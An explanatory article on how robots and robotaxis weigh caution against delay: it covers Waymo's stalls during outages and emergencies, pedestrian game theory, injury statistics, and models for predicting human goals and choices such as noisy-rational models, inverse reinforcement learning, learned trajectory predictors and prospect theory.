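On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

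Waymo explained the cause in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some cars stood waiting for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, "out of an abundance of caution".

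A check that takes a few seconds on a normal day can take much longer when many cars need it at once. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait 6 minutes. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so they might need to be freed in a particular order. That is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could be more decisive.

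A 2026 CNN investigation of Waymo documented hundreds of incidents from government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers often have to help with stalled robotaxis. But many of the incidents involved too little caution, with cars allegedly driving into construction zones and flooded streets and failing to give way to pedestrians. Waymo replied that such incidents occurred in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

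The stalls of 2026 had various causes:

- **Austin, March.** A robotaxi briefly delayed ambulances during a mass shooting. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026) attributes this to a malfunction, in which the car stalled and seemed confused about how to get out of the way.
- **Dallas, reported in June.** A robotaxi blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion. The car was slow to clear the route, and a remote dispatcher then asked for an officer's identification before acting, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). The dispatcher's part in the delay was a form of caution, but a human one.
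- **San Francisco, 4 July.** Cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic after a fireworks show, as Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports. Some people were stuck behind robotaxis for over three hours, according to Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Flat batteries have nothing to do with caution.
- **San Francisco, November.** Several cars stalled when heavy rain flooded the streets, an incident covered in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Stopping may have been right here. Earlier in the year, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several flooding incidents, including one in which a passenger escaped through the window of a car that had driven into floodwater.

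Onlookers often can't tell caution from a fault. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* reports that in May two robotaxis stood at a junction for 50 minutes, through ten green lights, while a driver behind them filmed the scene. They might have been waiting for permission to go, or their software might have failed.

Regulators have responded to both kinds of problem. In July, the US road safety regulator demanded urgent fixes after robotaxis blocked ambulances and fire engines and drove into active emergency scenes, according to the OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026). In November, Waymo recalled its robotaxi fleet for a software update after California banned the cars from freeways. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions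 where police were directing traffic.

Excessive caution in how the cars operated clearly caused only one of these stalls, the one during the power cut. Even then, the cars were waiting for confirmation, and there is no sign that they were planning for the worst that nearby people could do. The stalls are therefore weak evidence against worst-case planning itself, but better evidence against a common assumption behind it, that a stopped robot is a safe robot. A reward function that penalises only collisions gives a car no penalty for stopping in front of an ambulance.

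### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

People also adapt to a cautious machine. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze what happens when pedestrians know that a car will always give way. It compares the crossing to the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down but both lose badly if neither does.

The table gives made-up payoffs in seconds, with the pedestrian's first. Either side loses 5 seconds by waiting, and a crash is as bad for each as losing 100,000 seconds.

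| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | −100,000, −100,000 | 0, −5 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

As in the corridor, there are two stable outcomes in which one side is certain to go and the other to wait. Which one occurs depends on what the pedestrian expects. If q is the probability that the car keeps going, a pedestrian who steps out loses 100,000q seconds on average, while one who waits always loses 5. The pedestrian therefore does better by stepping out whenever q is below 1 in 20,000.

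A human driver might be distracted, drunk or in a hurry, so q is often higher than that and most people wait. If a car is certain to yield, q is zero, so a pedestrian who knows this will step out every time and the car will lose 5 seconds at every encounter. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could behave with impunity around automated cars, which would slow the cars down in cities and might discourage people from using them.

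This matters more on busier streets. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random, each steps straight out, and the car needs a 5-second gap between arrivals to go. By the same reasoning as in the corridor, it waits an average of 1.5 seconds if someone arrives every 10 seconds, 17 seconds if someone arrives every 2 seconds, and more than 2 minutes if someone arrives every second.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) studies a version of the game of chicken that unfolds over time. Two road users approach the same point, and at each turn both choose to go slowly or fast. They can signal their intentions only through their positions. The researchers found that optimal play for both must include some chance of a collision.

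The table above has a similar solution, in which each side keeps going once in 20,000 encounters, so they collide once in 400 million. Without some risk of being hit, the pedestrian would have no reason to wait. No company could sell a car that was programmed to run people over, however rarely, so Fox and colleagues suggest adding other ways of signalling and controlling the car that would reduce the chance of a collision.

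The simple game exaggerates the pedestrian's power. A car travelling at 13 m/s that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 17 m to stop. It will hit someone who steps out 10 m in front of it, however cautious its software is. Pedestrians can rely on the car to stop only if they leave it enough room and can tell it apart from cars with human drivers.

The outcome is also not obviously bad. In both stable outcomes, one side loses 5 seconds and the other loses nothing, so a car that always yields mostly transfers time from its passengers to people on foot. Millard-Ball thinks this could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking. The transfer becomes a net loss when a few pedestrians hold up a long line of cars, or when someone blocks a car for fun.

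There is less evidence on what people actually do. Only some of the people in Lo and colleagues' atrium study pushed past the robot, so a planner built on the assumption that everyone would exploit the robot would be wrong about many of them.

### Delay and injuries

A defender of caution can reply that fewer injuries justify the delay, and the current injury figures make this a serious argument. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer). For the period up to March, Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

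These are mostly the company's own figures, but Teoh and colleagues found similar results using federal crash reports and police data. In their study of the earlier miles, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

The comparison somewhat overstates the cars' safety, because about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. It also provides little evidence about deaths. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives a US rate of 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, only about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The researchers, who work at Waymo, add that only one company has published enough data for a rigorous analysis, so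 the results may not hold for other companies.

Still, the reduction in injuries is large enough to justify a good deal of delay. About one injury crash is avoided for every 320,000 miles. If caution added 10 seconds to every mile and accounted for all of the improvement, avoiding one injury crash would take about 890 hours of delay, and avoiding a serious one would take about 13,600 hours, which many people would accept.

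Some of a robotaxi's safety probably comes from never being drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and those advantages don't require it to hesitate. The injury figures don't show how much safety would be lost if the cars were a little bolder. Some of the people burdened by the cars' caution also never agreed to it, such as drivers stuck behind a stalled car or a patient waiting for an ambulance.

The argument therefore supports caution that prevents injuries, but not every extra metre of clearance. In Lo and colleagues' simulations, always assuming the worst added delay and prevented no collisions. However, the simulations included only 20 crossings, far too few to include the rare runner for whom the extra clearance is meant.

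## Predicting actions from goals

The robot in the corridor could go at once, without taking more risk, if it knew that the person was heading for door A and would never reach its path. People mostly walk to get somewhere, so the robot can guess the person's goal and use the guess to forecast their next steps. It can then improve the guess as it tracks their steps with a camera.

### The noisy-rational model

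Even if a robot knows a person's goal, the person won't always take the best step towards it. People dodge trolleys, drift while they read messages and change their minds. If the robot predicts only the best step, it gives every other step a probability of zero and can learn nothing from those steps when they happen.

The noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, gives every action some probability, but makes better actions exponentially more probable than worse ones:

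P(u | g) = exp(β × Q(u, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(u′, g))

Here u is an action, g is the goal, and Q(u, g) is the value of the action to someone with that goal, which depends on both the cost of the step and how much of the journey remains afterwards. The sum runs over every action u′ open to the person, so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how much more probability the model gives to better actions.

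In the corridor, the person can step straight on, sideways towards door A, or back. If they are heading for door B, straight on is best, a sideways step costs 1 unit more and a step back costs 2 units more. If they are heading for door A, sideways is best, straight on costs 1 more and back costs 2 more. With β = 2, the three exponentials are 1, e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018. Dividing each by their total, 1.154, gives these probabilities:

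| Next step | If heading for door A | If heading for door B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Sideways | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Back | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The robot can also use the table to infer the person's goal from their steps. The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the two goals. Bayes' rule updates it by multiplying each goal's probability by the probability of the observed step given that goal, then rescaling so that the total is 1. If the robot starts with 0.50 for each door and sees one sideways step, door A gets 0.50 × 0.87 and door B gets 0.50 × 0.12, so the belief in door A rises to 0.88. A second sideways step raises it to 0.98. A step back doesn't change the belief, because it is equally improbable for both goals.

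How much the robot learns from a step depends on β:

| β | Best step | Second best | Worst | Belief in door A after one sideways step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.99 |

At β = 0 the person moves at random, so their steps give no evidence about their goal. At β = 5 the model assigns nearly all the probability to one goal after a single step, which is dangerous if the person was only stepping around a puddle. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of cost, because doubling every cost and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

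### Why an exponential

The formula goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 rule that the ratio between the probabilities of two options should not depend on what else is available. If someone is seven times as likely to step forward as sideways, that should still hold when a bed blocks the way back.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how this leads to an exponential if the ratio depends only on the difference in value. Suppose that for someone heading for door B, stepping straight on is worth 1 unit more than stepping sideways, which is worth 1 unit more than stepping back. Both ratios are then the same number, k. Stepping straight on is worth 2 units more than stepping back, and that ratio must be k × k. Adding differences in value therefore multiplies the ratios, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. With β = 2, k is about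 7.4, and the person is about 55 times as likely to step straight on as back. Pitis offers the argument as a guide to how artificial agents should choose, so it is not evidence that people choose this way.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) assumes that people settle for options that are good enough, so their choices fall short of the best by some average amount. Many patterns of choice would produce the same average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that spreads probability as evenly as that average allows, which adds no further assumptions about the person. The result is again the noisy-rational model, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. In the corridor, β = 2 describes someone whose steps are on average 0.15 units worse than the best step.

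Luce's rule can give misleading probabilities when some of the options are nearly the same. Suppose a cleaning trolley stands in the middle of the corridor, with equally good ways round it on the left and right. If the programmer lists one path on each side, the model gives each side 50%. If the programmer lists three nearly identical paths on the right instead, the left drops to 25%, although nothing in the corridor has changed. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that Luce had discrete and clearly different options in mind, and proposes a version of the model that takes the similarity between paths into account. Pitis agrees that the rule fails for similar actions. The three steps in the corridor example are different enough to avoid the problem, but a robot's planner that compares thousands of paths is vulnerable to it.

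Other forms besides the exponential are plausible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which people misjudge the value of each option by a random amount and then choose the one that looks best. For one distribution of errors, these models make the same predictions as the noisy-rational model.

### From a belief to a decision

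To decide whether to cross, the robot has to turn its belief about doors into a forecast of positions. The probability that the person will be at position z′ after the next step is

P(z′) = Σ_g b(g) × Σ_u P(u | g) × [1 if step u leads to z′, otherwise 0]

where b(g) is the belief in goal g. Repeating the calculation from each possible new position gives the forecast for the step after that, and so on.

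Suppose the person is now only 4 m from the robot's path and takes two steps a second, each 0.7 m long. The robot needs 4 seconds to cross, which is eight steps, and six steps straight on would bring the person into its way. If the step probabilities stay the same throughout, someone heading for door B gets that far in time with probability 0.88. For someone heading for door A, the probability is below 0.0001. The chance of a conflict is therefore about 0.88 times the belief in door B:

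| What the robot has seen | Belief in door B | Chance of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| One sideways step | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| Two sideways steps | 0.02 | 0.016 |

The planner in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) heavily penalizes any position where the chance of a collision is 10% or more. If the robot applied that limit to the whole crossing, it would wait at first, still wait by a narrow margin after seeing one sideways step, and go after seeing two. It could then go after watching for one second, whereas the 12 m rule would make it wait until the person left the corridor.

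A limit of 10% is loose and makes sense only for a robot that replans many times a second and can still stop. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the robot would have to see four sideways steps, and by then the person would probably be at door A.

The accuracy of these probabilities depends on having the right list of goals and the right value of β. Bansal and colleagues' robot, which hit a person who walked between its two assumed goals, had the wrong list. They propose relying less on exact probabilities. Their method drops the actions that the model rates below a cut-off probability and treats the rest as equally possible, which gives a reachable set for the likely actions only. With a cut-off of 0.15, the robot in the corridor would still allow for a step straight on after one sideways step, when its probability is 0.21, but not after two, when it is 0.13. A moderate error in the belief often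 leaves the set unchanged. But the designer still has to choose the cut-off, and a high one can again make the robot rule out an action that the person then takes.

Lu and colleagues showed that robots can make such forecasts fast enough to use. Their program creates 8,192 simulated copies of a person. For each copy, it samples a goal and a value of β from the robot's current belief about both, then simulates random steps using the model's probabilities. The share of copies in each small square of the floor is the forecast probability that the person will be there. This takes about 8 milliseconds per person on a graphics processor.

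The researchers tested it in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 m, where a wheeled robot patrolled while up to five people walked between randomly chosen spots. The robot averaged 0.7 m/s with one planner and reached 1.1 m/s with another. At first it was too cautious because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free floor, so the researchers made the model rule out sudden fast movements by anyone standing still. The trial is good evidence about speed but not about safety. There were near-misses, which the researchers attributed to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed. Some forecasts went straight through obstacles, and the model didn't account for people changing course because of the robot, which they often did.

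### A test with 234 people

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured what goal prediction adds when people and robots work together. They recruited 234 people online and analysed the results of 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error. Each participant controlled an on-screen cartoon figure, which shared five or six tasks with a robot. Either could do some of the tasks alone, while others required both to be present together. The aim was to finish as quickly as possible, which made the game a shared version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of places.

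Every participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot planned the best division of tasks at the start and kept to it unless it became impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task, while the predictive robot replanned when the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot inferred the person's next task from their movement, using the noisy-rational model and Bayes' rule. For the other half, the software gave the robot the person's actual next task, which showed what perfect prediction would achieve.

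| Comparison | Time saved per round | Gain in rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive (inferred goals) over reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive (known goals) over reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

The robot that inferred goals was wrong about the person's next task 27% of the time, and 41% of the time on the hardest layout. It still kept about two-thirds of the time saving from perfect prediction, partly because it kept correcting its guesses, so a wrong one meant only a moment of walking in the wrong direction. It and the person went for the same task 9% of the time, compared with 15% for the reactive robot and 18% for the fixed one. Participants preferred the predictive robots, and this preference grew during the experiment.

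This is solid evidence that imperfect goal prediction can help a team, but it is less informative about predicting how people move. Participants only clicked on a task, and their figure then followed a curve that the researchers had drawn in advance, so the robot inferred human choices from movements that weren't human. Liu and colleagues also selected layouts on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, so the average saving may not carry over to other layouts. The experiment also involved no physical danger. A robot that is wrong 27% of the time about which task someone will do next is still useful, but the same error rate about which door they will use would be unacceptable if the robot then drove into their path.

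### Learning what people value

The costs of 0, 1 and 2 in the corridor were made up, but engineers can estimate such costs from data with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. The inverse problem is difficult because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If every route were worth zero, for example, any route a driver took would count as optimal.

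Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved this with the maximum-entropy principle. They described each route by 22 numbers, such as the miles of motorway and the count of left turns, and gave each number a weight. The reward of a route is the weighted sum, and its probability is proportional to exp(reward), so the weights replace β. The program starts with a guess at the weights and calculates the average of each number under the model. If real drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, for example, the program lowers the weight on left turns. It repeats this process until all 22 averages match those of real drivers.

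They used GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it the start and end of each trip. The model's most probable route covered 79% of the distance drivers took, compared with 72% for a program that always predicted the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route program.

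Most of that success comes from assuming that drivers take efficient routes to their destinations. The learned preferences added about 7 percentage points. Taxi drivers know the city and are paid to reach a destination, so the method may do worse with tourists.

Usually the destination is the unknown. Bayes' rule then gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(here → destination) / Z(start → destination)

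where Z adds up exp(reward) over all the routes between two points. The fraction is large if the driver has made good progress towards the destination and small if they have wasted time. In one of Ziebart and colleagues' examples, a taxi had set off west. That would have been a poor start for any of three destinations in the east, so nearly all the probability went to the two in the west, and past trips decided the split between them. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), applies the approach to predicting the next turn as well.

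The taxi model scores whole routes, while the corridor model scores one step at a time, so they can give the same route different probabilities. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Scoring whole routes gives each a probability of one third, while scoring at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a flaw, because they think equally good routes should be equally probable. But if the two routes that share a road differ by only one block, *LESS is More* gives a reason to prefer the uneven split, since drivers may well see only two real options.

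### Predicting without goals

Automated driving has largely moved to neural networks trained on recordings of traffic, which need no list of goals or reward function for the people they predict. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) describes a family of such networks at Waymo. The network receives the last five seconds of everyone's positions, headings and speeds, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then generates the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users together.

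It does this in much the same way as a language model writes text. For every half second, it gives a probability to each of a fixed set of small movements for each road user, based on what all eight have done so far. It then draws one movement for each road user. Repeating this process produces different futures, so a car may yield in one and go first in another. For some tests, the researchers drew 64 futures and grouped them into 12 typical ones. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to what really happened.

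The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Prediction errors fell steadily as the researchers increased computing power, model size and data together. When they had ten times the computing power, the best results came from making the network about four times as large and training it on nearly three times as many examples. Networks that predicted better also drove better in simulation once the researchers had adapted them to plan the car's own route. Earlier studies, by contrast, had often found that accurate forecasts did not lead to better driving.

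Lu and colleagues object that learned predictors need a lot of computing power and are hard to trust in safety-critical settings because nobody can see how they produce their predictions. The objection about trust is the stronger one. The objection about computing power is weak for cars, since Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best networks for this task were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power.

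Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied networks that had learned to drive from recorded scenes. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from a network's internal activity where a nearby car would be one to four seconds later. The probes were more accurate for cars going straight than for cars that were turning, probably because recorded traffic mostly goes straight. Before simulated collisions, a clear signal for the other car appeared only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, the networks left the road more often, apparently because they had come to rely on other cars as a cue for where to drive.

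The networks' predictions also affected their plans. When Jeon and colleagues altered the internal signal for another car's future position, the plan for the network's own car changed in 113 of 181 cases, and correcting a wrong prediction often led to a safer plan.

These networks learned from at most 90,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or about 225 hours, roughly a two-thousandth of Waymo's data. They relied less on other cars when trained on more scenes, so the faults may be smaller in commercial systems. A probe can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Still, the results show that a network can score well on average and fail in the moments that matter for safety.

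| | Goal-based model | Learned trajectory predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The person's recent movements, a list of goals and the cost of each action | Several seconds of everyone's movements, the road map and traffic lights |
| What comes out | A belief about the goal and a probability for each position | Sample futures for several road users at once |
| Data needed | None if a designer sets the costs, or thousands of trips to learn them | Up to hundreds of thousands of hours |
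| Where it fails | The real goal is not on the list, or many listed paths are nearly the same | Rare situations, and cues that only happened to go together in the recordings |

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction; Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in a driving simulation. Trucks blocked two of the three lanes ahead of a robot car, and its best move was to merge in front of a simulated human driver in the third. Both models had first learned from a driver alone on the road. The goal-based model assumed that drivers want to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room, and the robot merged from the start. The neural network's training data included no examples of a driver reacting to another car, and the robot using it let the human driver pass. More ordinary data did not help. The network performed as well as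 the goal-based model only when the researchers added recordings of the ideal manoeuvre, and it then needed about ten times as much data.

The researchers then violated the goal-based model's assumptions, for instance by giving the driver blind spots or a wish to stay ahead of the robot. The robot using the model still scored at least as well as the one using the network, but partly by luck. It wrongly expected the aggressive driver to slow down, and the bold merge that followed happened to earn a high reward. Because that success depended on misjudging the other driver, it is weak evidence for using the model on a real road.

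Swamy and colleagues expected neural networks to predict better than goal-based models once they had enough of the right data, and Waymo's recordings probably provide that data for ordinary traffic. A new hospital robot has no comparable recordings, so it is more realistic to start with a short list of doors a person might be heading for and a rough value of β, as long as the robot has some safeguard for when the person is heading for none of those doors.

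## Predicting choices that are not rational

The noisy-rational model treats people's mistakes as random slips around the best action. That works for a choice like sidestepping a puddle, but people also make mistakes in the same direction as one another. If most drivers brake when they would do better to keep going, a robot that expects them to keep going will be wrong about most of them.

As a blog post from Stanford AI Lab points out, the noisy-rational model never makes a worse action the most likely one, however we tune its rationality coefficient β. To predict a consistent mistake, the robot has to model how the options look to the person choosing.

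### Risk

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated car waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver, whose light has just turned yellow. If the driver accelerates, they have a 95% chance of getting through before the light turns red. Success saves a little time, but failure could mean a fine or a crash, so braking is better on average. An automated car that models the driver as noisily rational therefore expects them to brake, and it turns. If the driver accelerates instead, the two cars collide.

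Suppose making the light is worth $20 in saved time, being caught costs $500 and braking costs nothing. Accelerating is then worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 500 = −$6 on average. The noisy-rational model gives the driver a 35% chance of accelerating with β = 0.1 per dollar, and a 5% chance with β = 0.5. No positive β can raise the chance above 50%, because accelerating is worth less on average than braking.

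Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, can. It replaces each amount of money R with the value it seems to have:

v(R) = R^a if R is zero or more, and −λ(−R)^b if R is negative

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. Below 1, they make the step from $400 to $500 feel smaller than the step from $0 to $100. The number λ sets how much losses count compared with gains. The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight:

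w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

With c = 1 the weight equals the probability. At the values usually measured, which differ somewhat between gains and losses, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1, multiply each by the value of its outcome, and put the total into the noisy-rational formula in place of the true average. (When there are several gains or several losses, the theory weights cumulative probabilities, but the driver faces only one of each.)

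The table shows what different settings predict for the driver, with β = 0.1. Anything not mentioned in a row is left undistorted.

| Setting | How accelerating seems, in value | Chance of accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion | −6 | 0.35 |
| Large amounts feel smaller (a = b = 0.88) | +1.4 | 0.53 |
| Losses count half (λ = 0.5) | +6.5 | 0.66 |
| Losses count more than double (λ = 2.25) | −37 | 0.02 |
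| Distorted probabilities (c = 0.61 for gains, 0.69 for losses) | −44 | 0.01 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates (a = b = 0.88, λ = 2.25, c as above) | −53 | under 0.01 |

Making the light is 19 times as likely as being caught, so with undistorted probabilities the model predicts that the driver will run the light if a $500 fine feels less than 19 times as bad as $20 feels good. This can happen if the driver gives losses less weight than gains (any λ below 0.76 is enough) or if large amounts feel smaller than they are (with a = b = 0.88, the fine feels 17 times as bad). But the typical person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments felt losses more strongly than equal gains and treated a 5% risk as though it were about 11%. Such a person would brake even more reliably than the noisy-rational model predicts.

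The example also slightly exaggerates the noisy-rational robot's weakness. A robot that gave the driver a 35% chance of accelerating should not turn, even if accelerating was not the most likely action. It crashes only if β is high enough to make it confident that the driver won't accelerate. Lowering β everywhere would avoid this crash, but it would also make the robot's predictions less certain for people who are behaving sensibly.

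In the experiment, people erred towards stopping. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a late-return penalty. The light turned red either 95% of the time, which made stopping the better choice, or 5% of the time, which made accelerating better. Some questions had an 8-second limit. Some didn't give the probability of a red light, some stated it, and some reported that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated.

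Most people chose to stop in every version, including those where stopping was the worse choice. But when the researchers made one option much better than the other, 93% of choices were correct, so the bias toward stopping matters mainly when the options are close in value.

The researchers fitted both models to the answers and measured how far each model's predicted split was from the real one. The models did equally well when the light usually turned red, but the prospect-theory model was significantly closer when it rarely did, because it could represent drivers who overestimated both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it. A robot that didn't account for this bias would wait for a driver who was about to stop, which wastes time but doesn't cause a crash. The dangerous case, a driver who accelerates when they should brake, appeared only in a follow-up with simulated drivers.

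A second task ran the model on a real robot arm. A person and the arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always earned 20 points. The other took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In preliminary studies, according to Stanford AI Lab, people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time.

Ten people then built towers with the arm in the laboratory. After ten practice rounds, they did one round with each model. They chose the stable tower 75% of the time. The robot using the noisy-rational model predicted that they would choose the risky tower and often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the teams finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also rated that robot more efficient, but their preference for working with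 it fell just short of significance (p < 0.07).

This is reasonable evidence that a shared bias can mislead a robot and that modelling the bias helps, but it is weaker evidence for prospect theory in particular. In the two main studies, the researchers scored the models on the same choices they had fitted them to, which favours the model with more parameters. Prospect theory also predicted the choices in the cup task correctly only because the researchers fitted its parameters to people doing it. With Tversky and Kahneman's textbook estimates, the risky tower seems worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the theory would have predicted the wrong choice.

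A maze game in the paper's appendix is a fairer test because the researchers fitted the models to 17 people's moves in one maze and predicted their moves in another. Prospect theory again did significantly better. In the second maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, worth 1.25 on average. Yet 15 of the 17 turned down a path with a higher average payoff because it carried a 5% risk of losing 10 points. Overweighting small probabilities explains both choices, while a general preference for or against risk would explain only one.

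### Short-sightedness

People also choose what is comfortable now even when it makes their next movement harder. Someone who takes a mug from a robot may grab it in the easiest way, then find they have to twist their wrist or change their grip to put it on a shelf.

Dragan describes a study of such handovers, in which participants took an object from a robot and placed it at a goal. The robot assumed that the person shared its aim of keeping their own movements comfortable, but looked only at the present step:

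u_H*(u_R) = the action u_H with the highest immediate reward r(x, u_R, u_H)

The robot then chose its own grip to maximize the total reward over the whole task, given that greedy reply.

Suppose the robot holds the mug by its base. The person can take it by the rim, with a discomfort of 1 now and 6 at the shelf, or by the side, with 2 now and 1 at the shelf. A far-sighted person takes the side, for a total of 3, but a greedy one takes the rim, for a total of 7. If the robot holds the mug by the rim instead, its fingers block that grasp, so the greedy person also takes the side, for a total of 3. A robot that assumed people were far-sighted would rate the two grips equally.

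Dragan found that planning in this way guided people towards grasps that worked at the goal as well as at the handover. Her account is qualitative, so it explains the method better than it measures the benefit. The method is also unusual because the robot doesn't only prepare for a person's mistake, but plans so that the mistake does no harm. Steering people like this is easy to accept when the robot and the person share a goal, such as keeping the person's wrist comfortable, but it would be harder to accept from a machine designed to steer people for other purposes, such as selling them things.

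### Options that look alike

The noisy-rational model also overcounts options that people don't see as separate, like the three paths to the right of the trolley that cut the predicted chance of going left from 50% to 25%. In *LESS is More*, Bobu and colleagues correct this by dividing each path's score by the number of paths like it:

P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, other path)

R is the path's reward, and s is a similarity score that falls smoothly as two paths become more different. The sum includes the path itself. If the three right-hand paths count as fully alike and the left one as unlike them, each right-hand score is divided by 3 and the left one by 1. The left path again gets 50%, and the three on the right share the rest.

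The researchers tested this online on 80 people and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. The noisy-rational model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the corrected model predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the first prediction but not from the second. The sample is small, and the true figure could be from about 25% to 57%, but the noisy-rational model looks wrong. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the other two.

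The same fault affects what a robot learns about people. The noisy-rational model gives a low probability to a path with many close alternatives, however good the path is, so the robot learns too little from seeing someone take it. The robot also learns too much from seeing someone take a path with few close alternatives.

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. To estimate what each person cared about, the robot compared their movement with a random sample of other possible movements. In the laptop task, the correction made the robot's estimates depend less on which sample it drew, but only for samples of up to 100 movements. With 300 or more, it made no difference. When the robot learned from all 12 people at once, the corrected model was less consistent than the uncorrected one. A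 designer must also specify what makes two paths similar, which is again a claim about how people see their options.

### Learning the mistakes from data

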